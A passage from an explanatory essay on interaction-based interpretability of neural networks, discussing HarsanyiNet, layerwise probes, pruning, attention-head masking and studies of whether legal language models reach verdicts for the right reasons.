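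"AND" here refers only to whether variables are present. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ when both variables are present outputs 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on (1, 3). So the same unit can produce an interaction on one input and none on another, even when neither variable is masked.

The restrictions reduce accuracy surprisingly little on the datasets in the paper. The first five rows below compare HarsanyiNet with Deep ShapNet, an earlier network designed to make Shapley values easy to compute, and the last two compare it with conventional image classifiers.

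| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Comparison network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 99.16% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.34% | 73.51% |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.72% |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 59.70% |
| TV news commercials | 82.20% | 82.46% |
| Oxford flowers | 95.48% | 97.9% (ResNet-50) |
| Chest X-rays (COVIDx) | 96.75% | 96.3% (COVID-Net CXR-2) |

For comparison, the conventional networks in the pruning study discussed below reach about 92% on CIFAR-10. A HarsanyiNet also takes about twice as long to train per epoch as a conventional network of similar size.

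For flowers and X-rays, the HarsanyiNet receives features from a pretrained VGG-16, which has already done much of the visual processing. The correspondence between units and interactions doesn't cover that earlier processing. Each unit also adds at most one interaction, so the number of units limits the number of interactions. The version for tabular data has 300 units, while the 12 variables in the census data form 4,095 non-empty sets.

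The paper's experiments also check the correspondence indirectly by comparing Shapley values calculated from the hidden units' activations with those calculated by masking every combination of input variables. The two sets of values agree to within about one ten-millionth, a difference expected from rounding.

This shows that a reasonably accurate network can have units that match its interactions, but not that ordinary training produces such a network. An engineer could train a HarsanyiNet to imitate an existing classifier on masked inputs, and its interactions would then match the classifier's. We would know which units in the HarsanyiNet produce each interaction, but the original classifier might still work like network B.

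### Following interactions through the layers

For ordinary networks, Cheng and colleagues tried to find the layer at which each interaction appears. A hidden layer has many activations and no single score, so they kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer to perform the network's own task. They then masked parts of the input, recorded the probe's log odds for the correct answer, and computed AND-OR interactions from these values.

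One can compare interactions across layers without matching neurons in one layer with neurons in another, because the input variables are the same image patches or words throughout. For example, one can compare the effect of {eye, nose} in layer 3 directly with its effect in the network's final output.

If an interaction has the same sign in a layer's probe and in the final output, its shared strength is the smaller of the two absolute effects. If the signs differ, the shared strength is zero. Suppose the probe has effects of 3 for {eye, nose} and 1 for {eye, tail}, while the final output has effects of 2 for {eye, nose} and 2 for {nose, tail}. The shared strength is 2, and the total strength is 4 in both the probe and the output. Half of the output's interaction strength is therefore present in the layer, a fraction the paper calls the layer's completeness. Half of the layer's own strength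 is missing from the output, and this fraction is its redundancy.

The main experiments used three image networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10: a seven-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. They also used two language networks, DistilBERT and BERT-base, which classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. The samples were fairly small, with 100 digits, 30 photographs and 50 ten-word sentences.

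In most of the networks, the early and middle layers already contained much of the final set of interactions, along with many that later disappeared. Completeness increased through the layers, while redundancy first rose and then fell. High-order interactions were less complete than low-order ones even in late layers. The details varied considerably:

| Network and task | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
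| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, both image datasets | Gain final interactions | Gain final interactions | Mainly drop high-order interactions |
| VGG-11 and the fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | Few usable interactions | Gain final interactions with little redundancy | Little further change |
| DistilBERT and BERT-base, sentiment | Few final interactions | Gain final and redundant interactions | Mainly drop high-order, redundant interactions |

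Cheng and colleagues conclude that later layers in most networks mainly remove redundant interactions. The second row doesn't fit that description, so the pattern isn't a general rule about depth.

A probe finds what a linear classifier can read from a layer, but later layers may not use the same information or combine it in the same way. Suppose a hidden layer has separate units for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and the rest of the network uses only the first two. A probe may use the third unit because it helps with the task. We would then find an interaction in the layer that doesn't affect the network's output.

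A probe can find an interaction even in an untrained layer. If the layer has enough ReLU units with random weights, some weighted sum of their activations will reproduce exclusive-or on all four inputs. A probe trained on exclusive-or would therefore find a pair effect, even though only the probe was trained. Repeating the layerwise analysis on untrained networks would show how many of the interactions arise this way.

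Cheng and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix. They accept that what a probe infers may not match what the original model uses, and call this perspective central to their research. They answer that networks learn many redundant features in middle layers and forget them later, and that their method measures this change. They say they chose a linear probe to learn how far features could be used directly for classification, not how much information a more powerful classifier could extract. They cite the similarity between interactions in neighbouring layers as partial evidence that the method is faithful.

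A linear probe is a sensible choice for that purpose, but the rest of the reply assumes the point in dispute. If a probe has an interaction that the final output lacks, the network may have encoded the interaction and then discarded it, or the probe may have built it from information that the network uses differently. Both would appear as redundancy in the results. Similarity between neighbouring layers doesn't settle this, because blocks in ResNets and BERT models add their results to the features they receive. Much of a layer's content therefore passes to the next, and we would expect probes on the two layers to agree.

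The score is also a problem for the image networks, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes and a probe's log odds can contain interactions caused by competition among its ten logits. The sentiment task has two classes, so it doesn't have this problem, but its AND-OR effects still depend on how the fitting procedure divides the output.

The layerwise results associate interactions with layers but don't locate the steps that produce them. To test whether later layers use the direction that the probe reads, one could change the layer's activations along that direction and run the rest of the network. If the interaction then disappeared from the final output, that would be evidence that the later layers use it.

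### Removing parts of a network

Pruning does intervene on the network itself. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* removes increasing shares of the parameters from ResNet-56 and VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10, and compares the interactions before and after. An interaction counts as preserved if it is still present with the same sign. Low-order interactions involve one to three variables, and high-order interactions involve four or more. The paper divides the results into three phases:

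| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters removed from ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | up to 39.7% | up to 50.2% |
| Parameters removed from VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | up to 77.4% | up to 99.2% |
| Accuracy | stays near 92.1% | falls to about 10.3% | stays near 10.0% |
| Low-order strength preserved | about 82% | about 10% by the end | about 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | about 30% | about 1% by the end | about 1% |

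CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The networks lose most of their high-order interactions before accuracy changes and most of their low-order interactions as accuracy collapses.

The paper also measures how much the removed effects cancel out. If pruning removes effects of +3 and −2.8, their sum is 0.2 and their absolute values sum to 5.8, so the offsetting ratio is $1-0.2/5.8\approx0.97$. This ratio was about 0.96 in the first phase and 0.75 in the second, so the effects removed in the first phase nearly cancelled out.

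From a similar experiment on single parts of networks, the paper concludes that the loss of non-offsetting low-order interactions is "the direct cause" of the lower performance. Elsewhere it calls the link a correlation, which is closer to what it measures, because the accuracy and the interactions are both computed from the pruned network's outputs. By universal matching, the effects add up to the log odds of the correct answer, so removing effects that cancel hardly changes those log odds, while removing effects that don't cancel usually does. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same scores to every input has no interactions left and can't perform better than chance. Pruning causes both the loss of interactions and the drop in performance, and the experiment doesn't remove low-order interactions independently of the outputs.

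High-order interactions may also disappear early in pruning for a simple reason. Independent errors in the masked outputs build up in high-order effects, as we saw earlier, so the same disturbance from pruning would change an eighth-order effect about eight times as much as a pair effect. Real disturbances aren't independent, and the fitting procedure tolerates small errors, so this can be only part of the reason. But it would make high-order effects fragile under almost any change to a network, wherever the change occurred. The paper states that it has no rigorous proof of why low-order interactions survive pruning better.

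The experiments on single parts of the network come closer to locating a mechanism. They remove one residual block (a group of layers whose result is added to its input) or prune hidden feature dimensions, then measure how much the test loss increases. The full study covers eight image classifiers and four language models.

| | Parts that hardly affect performance | Parts that affect it substantially |
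| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-order strength preserved | about 70% | about 40% |
| High-order strength preserved | about 15% | about 10% |
| Offsetting ratio of removed effects | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Here we know which block is missing. If an interaction disappears when we remove block 7 but survives the removal of any other block, the network needs block 7 to produce it. However, the paper's summary figures combine all interactions of low or high order, so they don't show which block a particular interaction depends on. A researcher could find this out with the same type of experiment by listing the interactions that disappear when each block is removed.

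An interaction may depend on a block that doesn't combine the variables. Suppose one block carries $x_1$, a second carries $x_2$, and a third multiplies them. Removing any of the three removes the interaction, but only the third combines the two inputs.

### Exchanging low and high layers

Another way to test a layer's role is to give two networks the same weights in that layer and let other things vary. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* to find out why some inputs have much more complex interactions than others. They measured an input's complexity by the average order of its interactions, weighted by strength. If first-order effects have a total strength of 3 and fifth-order effects a total strength of 1, the average is $(3\times1+1\times5)/4=2$. They call inputs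 with a high average order "confusing samples".

Different networks often disagree about which inputs these are, even when the networks have similar accuracy. To find out why, the experiments compared pairs of networks on the same test inputs:

| What the two networks share | What differs | Average orders on the same inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture, training data, initial high layers | Low layers | Very different |
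| Architecture, low layers, initial high layers | Training data | More similar |
| Architecture, low layers, training data | Initial high layers | Similar |
| Low layers, training data | Architecture above the low layers | Similar |

Most of the experiments used ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and Bert-Tiny on film-review sentences. The low layers were the first nine convolutional layers of ResNet-56 and the first transformer block of Bert-Tiny. The architecture comparison used a ResNet-56 and a ResNet-32 with the same first nine layers. In another test, two networks trained on different sets of 1,000 photographs had similar confusing samples even when they shared only the first layer.

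This is stronger evidence about location than the layerwise study provides, because it comes from deliberately changing the weights in a known part of the network. But it locates the source of a fairly broad property, since two networks could both have an average order of 4 on a photograph without sharing any interactions. The comparison is also presented in scatter plots, where points near the diagonal indicate similar networks, so it is hard to tell how much more influence the low layers have.

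The test also treated low and high layers unevenly. The different low layers came from other, fully trained networks, while the different high layers were only starting points for further training. That training might make the two sets of high layers more alike before the comparison. A more balanced test would take both sets of high layers from trained networks.

For the photographs, the masking method may explain part of the result. In the low-layer study, Zhang and colleagues masked intermediate features instead of pixels, so the same masking can remove different information in networks with different low layers. Networks that share the layers up to the masked one have the same features and masked states. We would expect their interactions to be more alike for that reason alone, even if the low layers had no special role in combining image parts. Repeating the image experiments with pixel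 masking would separate these explanations. The Bert-Tiny experiments mask word embeddings, so this concern applies to them only if the two networks' embeddings differ.

### Masking attention heads instead of words

All of these studies start with interactions between parts of the input and then try to connect them with parts of the network. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues also used ProxySPEX more directly, treating a language model's attention heads as the variables. They switched off different combinations of heads while the model answered questions, and estimated interactions from the resulting outputs. They found interactions between heads in the same layer and in different layers.

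These interactions have a location by construction, since each variable is a known component. They can also reveal things that testing one head at a time would miss. Suppose that either of two heads alone is enough to raise the correct answer's score by 2, and that having both raises it no further. Removing one head from the complete model then changes nothing, but the AND effects are 2 for each head and −2 for the pair. The negative pair effect shows that either head can replace the other. (ProxySPEX measures Fourier coefficients instead of AND effects, but these also reflect such dependence.)

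An interaction between two heads doesn't tell us which words either head combines, just as an interaction between two words doesn't tell us which heads combine them. To connect the two, we can treat words and components as variables in the same experiment. For two words and a component $u$, the AND effect of all three is

$$I(\{1,2,u\})=I_{u\text{ present}}(\{1,2\})-I_{u\text{ removed}}(\{1,2\})$$

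The three-way effect between two words and a component is the change in the words' interaction when we restore the component. If "not" and "good" have an interaction of −4 in the complete classifier and −1 without a certain head, the three-way effect is −3.

Three-way effects distinguish the two exclusive-or networks, even though the interactions between their inputs are identical. In network A, removing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ changes the pair effect from −2 to 0, so the three-way effect is −2. Removing the other unit leaves the pair effect unchanged. In network B, removing either unit changes the pair effect from −2 to −1, so each has a three-way effect of −1.

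We can't tell from a three-way effect whether a component combines two inputs or only carries one of them. To find out, we also need to record the component's activation on each masked state and compute the pair effect in that activation.

| What the component does | Pair effect in its activation | Change in the output's pair effect when removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combines the inputs, and the output uses the result | Yes | Yes |
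| Carries only one of the inputs | No | Yes |
| Combines the inputs, but later layers ignore the result | Yes | No |

The first row describes a component that corresponds to an interaction in a useful sense. HarsanyiNet guarantees that such components exist when an interaction is nonzero. The layerwise study provides evidence like that in the middle column, although for a probe's reading of a whole layer. Removing single blocks provides evidence like that in the right-hand column. Neither approach includes both measurements for the same interaction and component, so the results show correlations between interactions and parts of a network but don't establish which part computes a particular interaction.

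For small inputs, both measurements are practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head on a prompt with ten variables takes $145\times1{,}024=148{,}480$ runs, including those for the complete model. A head's output is a list of numbers, so one would have to choose a direction in which to read it, such as the direction that favours one answer over another. Repeating the removals with interchange interventions would also be sensible, because setting a head to zero can give later layers activations they never normally receive. A head whose removal changes nothing may still combine the words if another head can take its place, so it would be worth testing pairs of heads where removing single heads has no effect.

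## Interactions as evidence of what a network has learned

Papers from Zhang's group often describe interactions as knowledge that a network has acquired. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tracked interactions during training in *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*. They call an interaction "reliable" if it persists throughout training and "forgotten" if it starts out strong and then fades. They describe both as "efficiently learned knowledge".

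"Knowledge" can mean several things here. Suppose a language model reads that Andy chased Charlie with an axe, and it answers that Andy committed assault. Someone could then claim any of the following:

- *Joint dependence:* the score for "assault" depends jointly on "chased" and "with an axe".
- *Representation:* the model represents a concept, such as an armed attack.
- *Steps:* the model works out what Andy did and then matches it to an offence.

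### What interactions can say about each claim

Interactions are best suited to the first claim. Take two variables $i$ and $j$, and let $T$ be any set of other variables that stay unmasked. Universal matching gives

$$\bigl[v(x_{T\cup\{i,j\}})-v(x_{T\cup\{j\}})\bigr]-\bigl[v(x_{T\cup\{i\}})-v(x_T)\bigr]=\sum_{R\subseteq T}I(R\cup\{i,j\})$$

The left side is the effect of unmasking $i$ when $j is present, minus its effect when $j$ is masked. This difference is 0 in every masked state if and only if every set containing both variables has an AND effect of 0. Otherwise, the two variables jointly affect the output in at least one masked state. A single zero doesn't rule out joint dependence, because {chased, with an axe} could have no effect while {chased, with an axe, bit} has a large one. The test also requires exact AND effects, not a fitted AND-OR list.

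Interactions provide only indirect evidence of what a network represents. A model with a concept of armed attack should respond to "ran after him carrying a hatchet" much as it does to other descriptions of an armed attack. Finding the same interaction across many paraphrases would support the claim that the model has this concept, although a collection of separate phrase detectors could produce the same result. Finding no interaction wouldn't refute the claim, because a model can represent a concept without using it for the answer being tested.

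Ren and colleagues look inside the network by using the ten main directions of variation in a middle layer as their input variables. But they acknowledge that the resulting interactions have "mixed semantics", so we can't tell from a stable interaction between two directions which concept either one represents.

For the third claim, interactions can rule out a fully specified procedure. If a model added a separate contribution for each phrase to the difference between two logits, that difference would have no AND effects above first order, so one large pair effect would refute this account. Finding no effects above first order wouldn't confirm it, because other procedures can produce the same masked outputs.

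| Claim | Interactions can confirm it? | Interactions can refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint dependence | Yes, for the masked states tested | Yes, for the masked states tested |
| Representation | No, but recurrence across paraphrases supports it | No, since the output may not use the concept |
| Steps | No | Yes, if the proposed steps predict different masked outputs |

### Right verdicts that depend on the wrong phrases

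*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) uses interactions to examine whether a language model can give the right legal verdict for bad reasons. Chen, Huang and colleagues published a later version, *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026), with the same design, measure and main findings.

The researchers tested two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. They drew 100 cases from each of five English and Chinese datasets. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case as input variables. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase, by majority vote, as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading, such as descriptions of what somebody else did.

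An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers split each OR effect equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. Their main measure is the fraction of the total absolute effect of all salient interactions that is reliable. For example, if the only salient interactions are an AND effect of 3 from a relevant phrase and an OR effect of 2 from a relevant phrase and a forbidden one, the fraction is $(3+1)/(3+2)=80\%$.

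They report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict, in general-purpose and legal models alike. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly answers that Andy committed assault, but some of its largest effects come from phrases about Bob's actions:

| Phrase | Label | AND effect on "assault" |
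| --- | --- | --- |
| slightly injured | Relevant | 0.47 |
| bit | Relevant | 0.33 |
| death | Forbidden | −1.04 |
| with a shovel | Forbidden | 0.93 |
| injuring | Forbidden | 0.19 |

In this case, only 41.5% of SaulLM's interaction strength was reliable, and 44.5% of BAI-Law's. In another case, Andy knocks Bob unconscious with a punch, and the irrelevant phrases include "anger" and "dissatisfaction". The reliable share there was 76.9% for SaulLM and 77.0% for BAI-Law.

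To interpret these numbers, we need to know what a model with no legal judgment would score. In the shovel case, four phrases are relevant, two are irrelevant and four are forbidden. A model that gave each single phrase the same effect would score 40%, and one that gave each pair the same AND effect would score 31%. In the punch case, four phrases are relevant and none are forbidden, so the same two models would score 40% and 67%. SaulLM's 41.5% in the shovel case is therefore poor, since it is barely above the better of the two models. Its 76.9% in the punch case is less reassuring than it looks, since it is only about 10 points above the better model.

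The ratio also covers only salient effects, so it doesn't describe everything that affects the score. In the punch case, SaulLM's 50 largest effects had an average strength of 0.078 and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005, which gives a total of 3.9 for the large effects and about 10 for the small ones. Many of the small effects may be noise.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that forbidden phrases have much influence on the verdict, either. The three forbidden effects in the table have a total strength of 2.16, but they mostly cancel, so their sum is only 0.08. The researchers found that such cancellation removed 63% to 98% of the interaction strength in every combination of model and dataset except one, where it removed 30%. They treat cancelling interactions as a sign of unreliable reasoning. But if one forbidden phrase raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, the score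 for the complete case may be the same as if the model had ignored both.

The AND effect of "death" alone also comes from comparing the text with all ten phrases masked to the text with only the other nine masked. Both versions name Andy and Bob but hide what either of them did, so even a careful reader might let Charlie's death influence a guess about Andy's offence. Masking only "death" and measuring the change in score would show how much the phrase matters in the complete case.

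Changing a victim's occupation provided more direct evidence. In a case where two men with a knife robbed "a judge", SaulLM answered "Robbery". Its answer was the same for a lawyer or a policeman, but became "Not mentioned" for a volunteer or a programmer. This test uses ordinary text without masking.

The reliability ratio captures only part of this bias. The AND effect of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for a judge to 0.06 for a volunteer. This effect counts as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and the occupation is irrelevant rather than forbidden.

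The study's main conclusion is that a correct verdict can depend on phrases that shouldn't matter. This conclusion requires only the first claim, that the output depends on parts of the input, jointly or individually. The dependence would be just as troubling whether the model looked up the word "judge" in a list or had an elaborate concept of social status. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion without using interactions, finding that language models' interpretations of legal texts are sensitive to subtle changes in the prompt.

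Some of the researchers' other conclusions need more evidence. They say that the model tends to memorize sensitive words instead of understanding who performed which action. This is a claim about what the model represents, but the ten phrases in the shovel case include no names, so no interaction in the list can connect "Bob" with "with a shovel". Swapping the two names throughout the text would be a better first test.

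They also argue that the prevalence of low-order interactions challenges the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But a long series of steps can produce a low-order result. The recurrent network discussed earlier, for example, computed several three-way combinations and then output a single starting state. The study also scores the verdict directly after the case, with no written reasoning in between.

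### What it means for models to share interactions

In the August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt and chose a next word that both ranked most likely. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. In each pair, the two models shared a high proportion of their interaction effects, especially at first and second order. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where there were very few interactions.

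Lou and colleagues studied more models, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, on financial texts and WikiText. They found that advanced models shared more interactions with each other. Shared interactions also tended to involve fewer words and to cancel each other less than non-shared ones.

One interpretation is that the models learned the same thing, and another is that they may work quite differently inside in ways that interactions can't reveal. Both can be true if "the same thing" means that the models depend on the same phrases in the same direction, which is what the experiments measure. The interpretations conflict if it means that the models use the same internal steps, and Lou and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind the consistency remain open.

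Several features of the comparison favor agreement between the models. The researchers select words that both models predict, and their joint extraction method, described earlier, favors shared interactions. More advanced models may also share more interactions because they predict text better, which makes their outputs more similar. The difference in cancellation between shared and non-shared interactions could partly reflect their numbers, since Lou and colleagues describe the shared ones as few and the non-shared ones as numerous. If effects have equal sizes and random signs, about 25% of their total strength remains after cancellation in a list of 10, but only 8% in a list of 100.

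To separate the two readings, one could test whether models that share an interaction also carry it internally in a similar form. For example, both models might have a positive effect for {strong, spatial} when predicting "variation". A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Using other texts, fit a linear map that translates activations at the last word from a layer of one model into a layer of the other.
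2. Run the first model with "spatial" replaced by an unrelated word, and translate the resulting activations.
3. Paste them into the second model while it reads the original prompt, and check whether the second model's output changes as it would if its own prompt had the unrelated word.
4. Repeat this for many shared and non-shared interactions of similar order and strength.

If the transfer worked much better for shared interactions than for unshared ones, sharing would be evidence of similar internal processing. If it worked equally for both, sharing would be evidence about the models' outputs but would reveal little about their steps. The map should be simple and tested on new phrases, because a flexible map could learn to combine the words itself. The test should also cover several layers, since two models can reach the same intermediate result in different ways.

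### Simple interactions generalize better

Zhang and colleagues also asked which interactions reflect patterns that hold beyond a network's own training data. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training set in half and trained one VGG-16 image classifier on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the second.

Over 70% of the first-order interaction effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75% at sixth order. The generalizable share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. After eight epochs, most of the interaction effect was in the first two orders, which already generalized well. Medium- and high-order interactions grew later, as the network began to overfit.

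In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define generalization without a second network. They average each interaction over the training inputs and over the test inputs, keeping positive and negative effects separate. They then take the smaller of each pair of training and test averages, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 3 and 1 in training but 2 and 1 in testing, the similarity is $(2+1)/(3+1)=75\%$. This measure also gives higher values for low-order interactions.

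The two results together are good evidence that simple patterns are more stable. They are useful for the first claim about knowledge, because a dependence that appears in only one half of the data is more likely to be an accident of training. But the percentages for different orders aren't directly comparable, because ten variables give 10 possible first-order sets and 210 sixth-order sets. If each network had five salient AND effects of each order, with random positions and signs, about 25% of the first-order effects would match by chance but only 1.2% of the sixth-order ones. By this standard, the 32.75% at sixth order may be the more surprising result. Errors also build up in high-order effects, which could make two networks appear to disagree about patterns they both learned.

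Neither test compares the networks' internal steps. One network could recognize a wheel from its rim and another from its spokes, and the image block containing the wheel could have the same positive effect in both.

### If knowledge belongs to the whole function

A proponent could reply that none of this matters, because knowledge is a property of the whole function. A pupil who always multiplies correctly knows how to multiply, whether they remember the table or add repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues say that the entire network encodes interactions, so on this view looking for them in particular neurons would be a mistake.

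This reply works for some purposes. If a court wants to know whether a model's verdict changes with the victim's occupation, it can change the occupation and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes, the model has failed the test, whatever researchers later discover about its attention heads. Interactions can make such an audit more thorough by revealing factors that matter only in combination.

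The reply is less helpful for predicting what the model will do on untested inputs. Exclusive-or networks A and B have identical interactions for (1, 1), yet one outputs 1 and the other 0 when both inputs are 0.5. SaulLM's interactions for a case about a judge didn't reveal its answer for a programmer, so the researchers had to test that separately. Interactions describe only a small part of the function, whereas someone who knew the whole function would already know the output for every input. A correct account of the mechanism can help predict the other outputs by explaining which changes to the input should matter.

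Even complete knowledge of the function isn't enough for editing a network. Networks B and C compute $|x_1-x_2|$ for all real numbers, so they agree on everything a proponent of the reply could ask about. Suppose we train only their output weights, using gradient descent on the single input (1, 0), until the answer there falls from 1 to 0:

| Input | Both networks before | B after | C after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
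| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In B, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is the only one active on (1, 0), and it is inactive on (1, 1). In C, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ is active on both inputs, so changing its weight to correct one answer worsens the other. The two networks computed the same function and had the same interactions before the edit, but the same edit had different side effects.

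Zhang and colleagues propose "communicative learning", in which people would inspect and adjust a network's logic at the level of interactions. They may well be able to train a legal model until the interaction involving "a judge" disappears. But they would still need to know what else the affected weights do, or test many other cases, to find out whether the training had damaged the model's other judgments.

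### Inputs the network never saw in training

Even claims about outputs face a further difficulty, because networks ordinarily train on complete sentences and photographs, whereas most masked states are heavily altered. A sentence split into ten phrases has 1,024 states, of which 638 hide at least half the phrases and only 11 hide one or none. A network's response to the other 1,013 may depend on how it happens to treat unfamiliar inputs.

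The baseline values described earlier only partly solve this problem. Ren and colleagues say that mean values reduce it, but a photograph with several uniform patches is still unusual, even if the patches have a typical color. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but not texts with most of the important words masked.

Suppose two models give identical answers to every natural sentence, but one treats the baseline vector as a blank and the other treats it as a comma. Their interactions could differ even though they have learned the same things about language. Differences in interactions are therefore weak evidence that two models have learned different things, unless the differences also appear on natural inputs.

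If two models respond similarly to hundreds of masked versions of a prompt, that is more informative than their agreement on the original, because training doesn't directly teach models how to respond to masked inputs. But we still can't tell from this whether the models would agree on natural sentences with different facts.

Researchers could study such sentences by using natural alternatives as baseline values. In the robbery case, "Wednesday" could become "Thursday", "a judge" could become "a programmer", and "holding a knife" could become "holding a map". One alternative for each of the ten phrases would give 1,024 mostly readable versions of the case, and the interaction formulas would work unchanged. An effect would then describe the result of replacing one fact with another rather than removing it, so it would depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. But for someone auditing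 a legal model, it is more useful to know whether a programmer gets the same verdict as a judge than how the model responds to a missing occupation.
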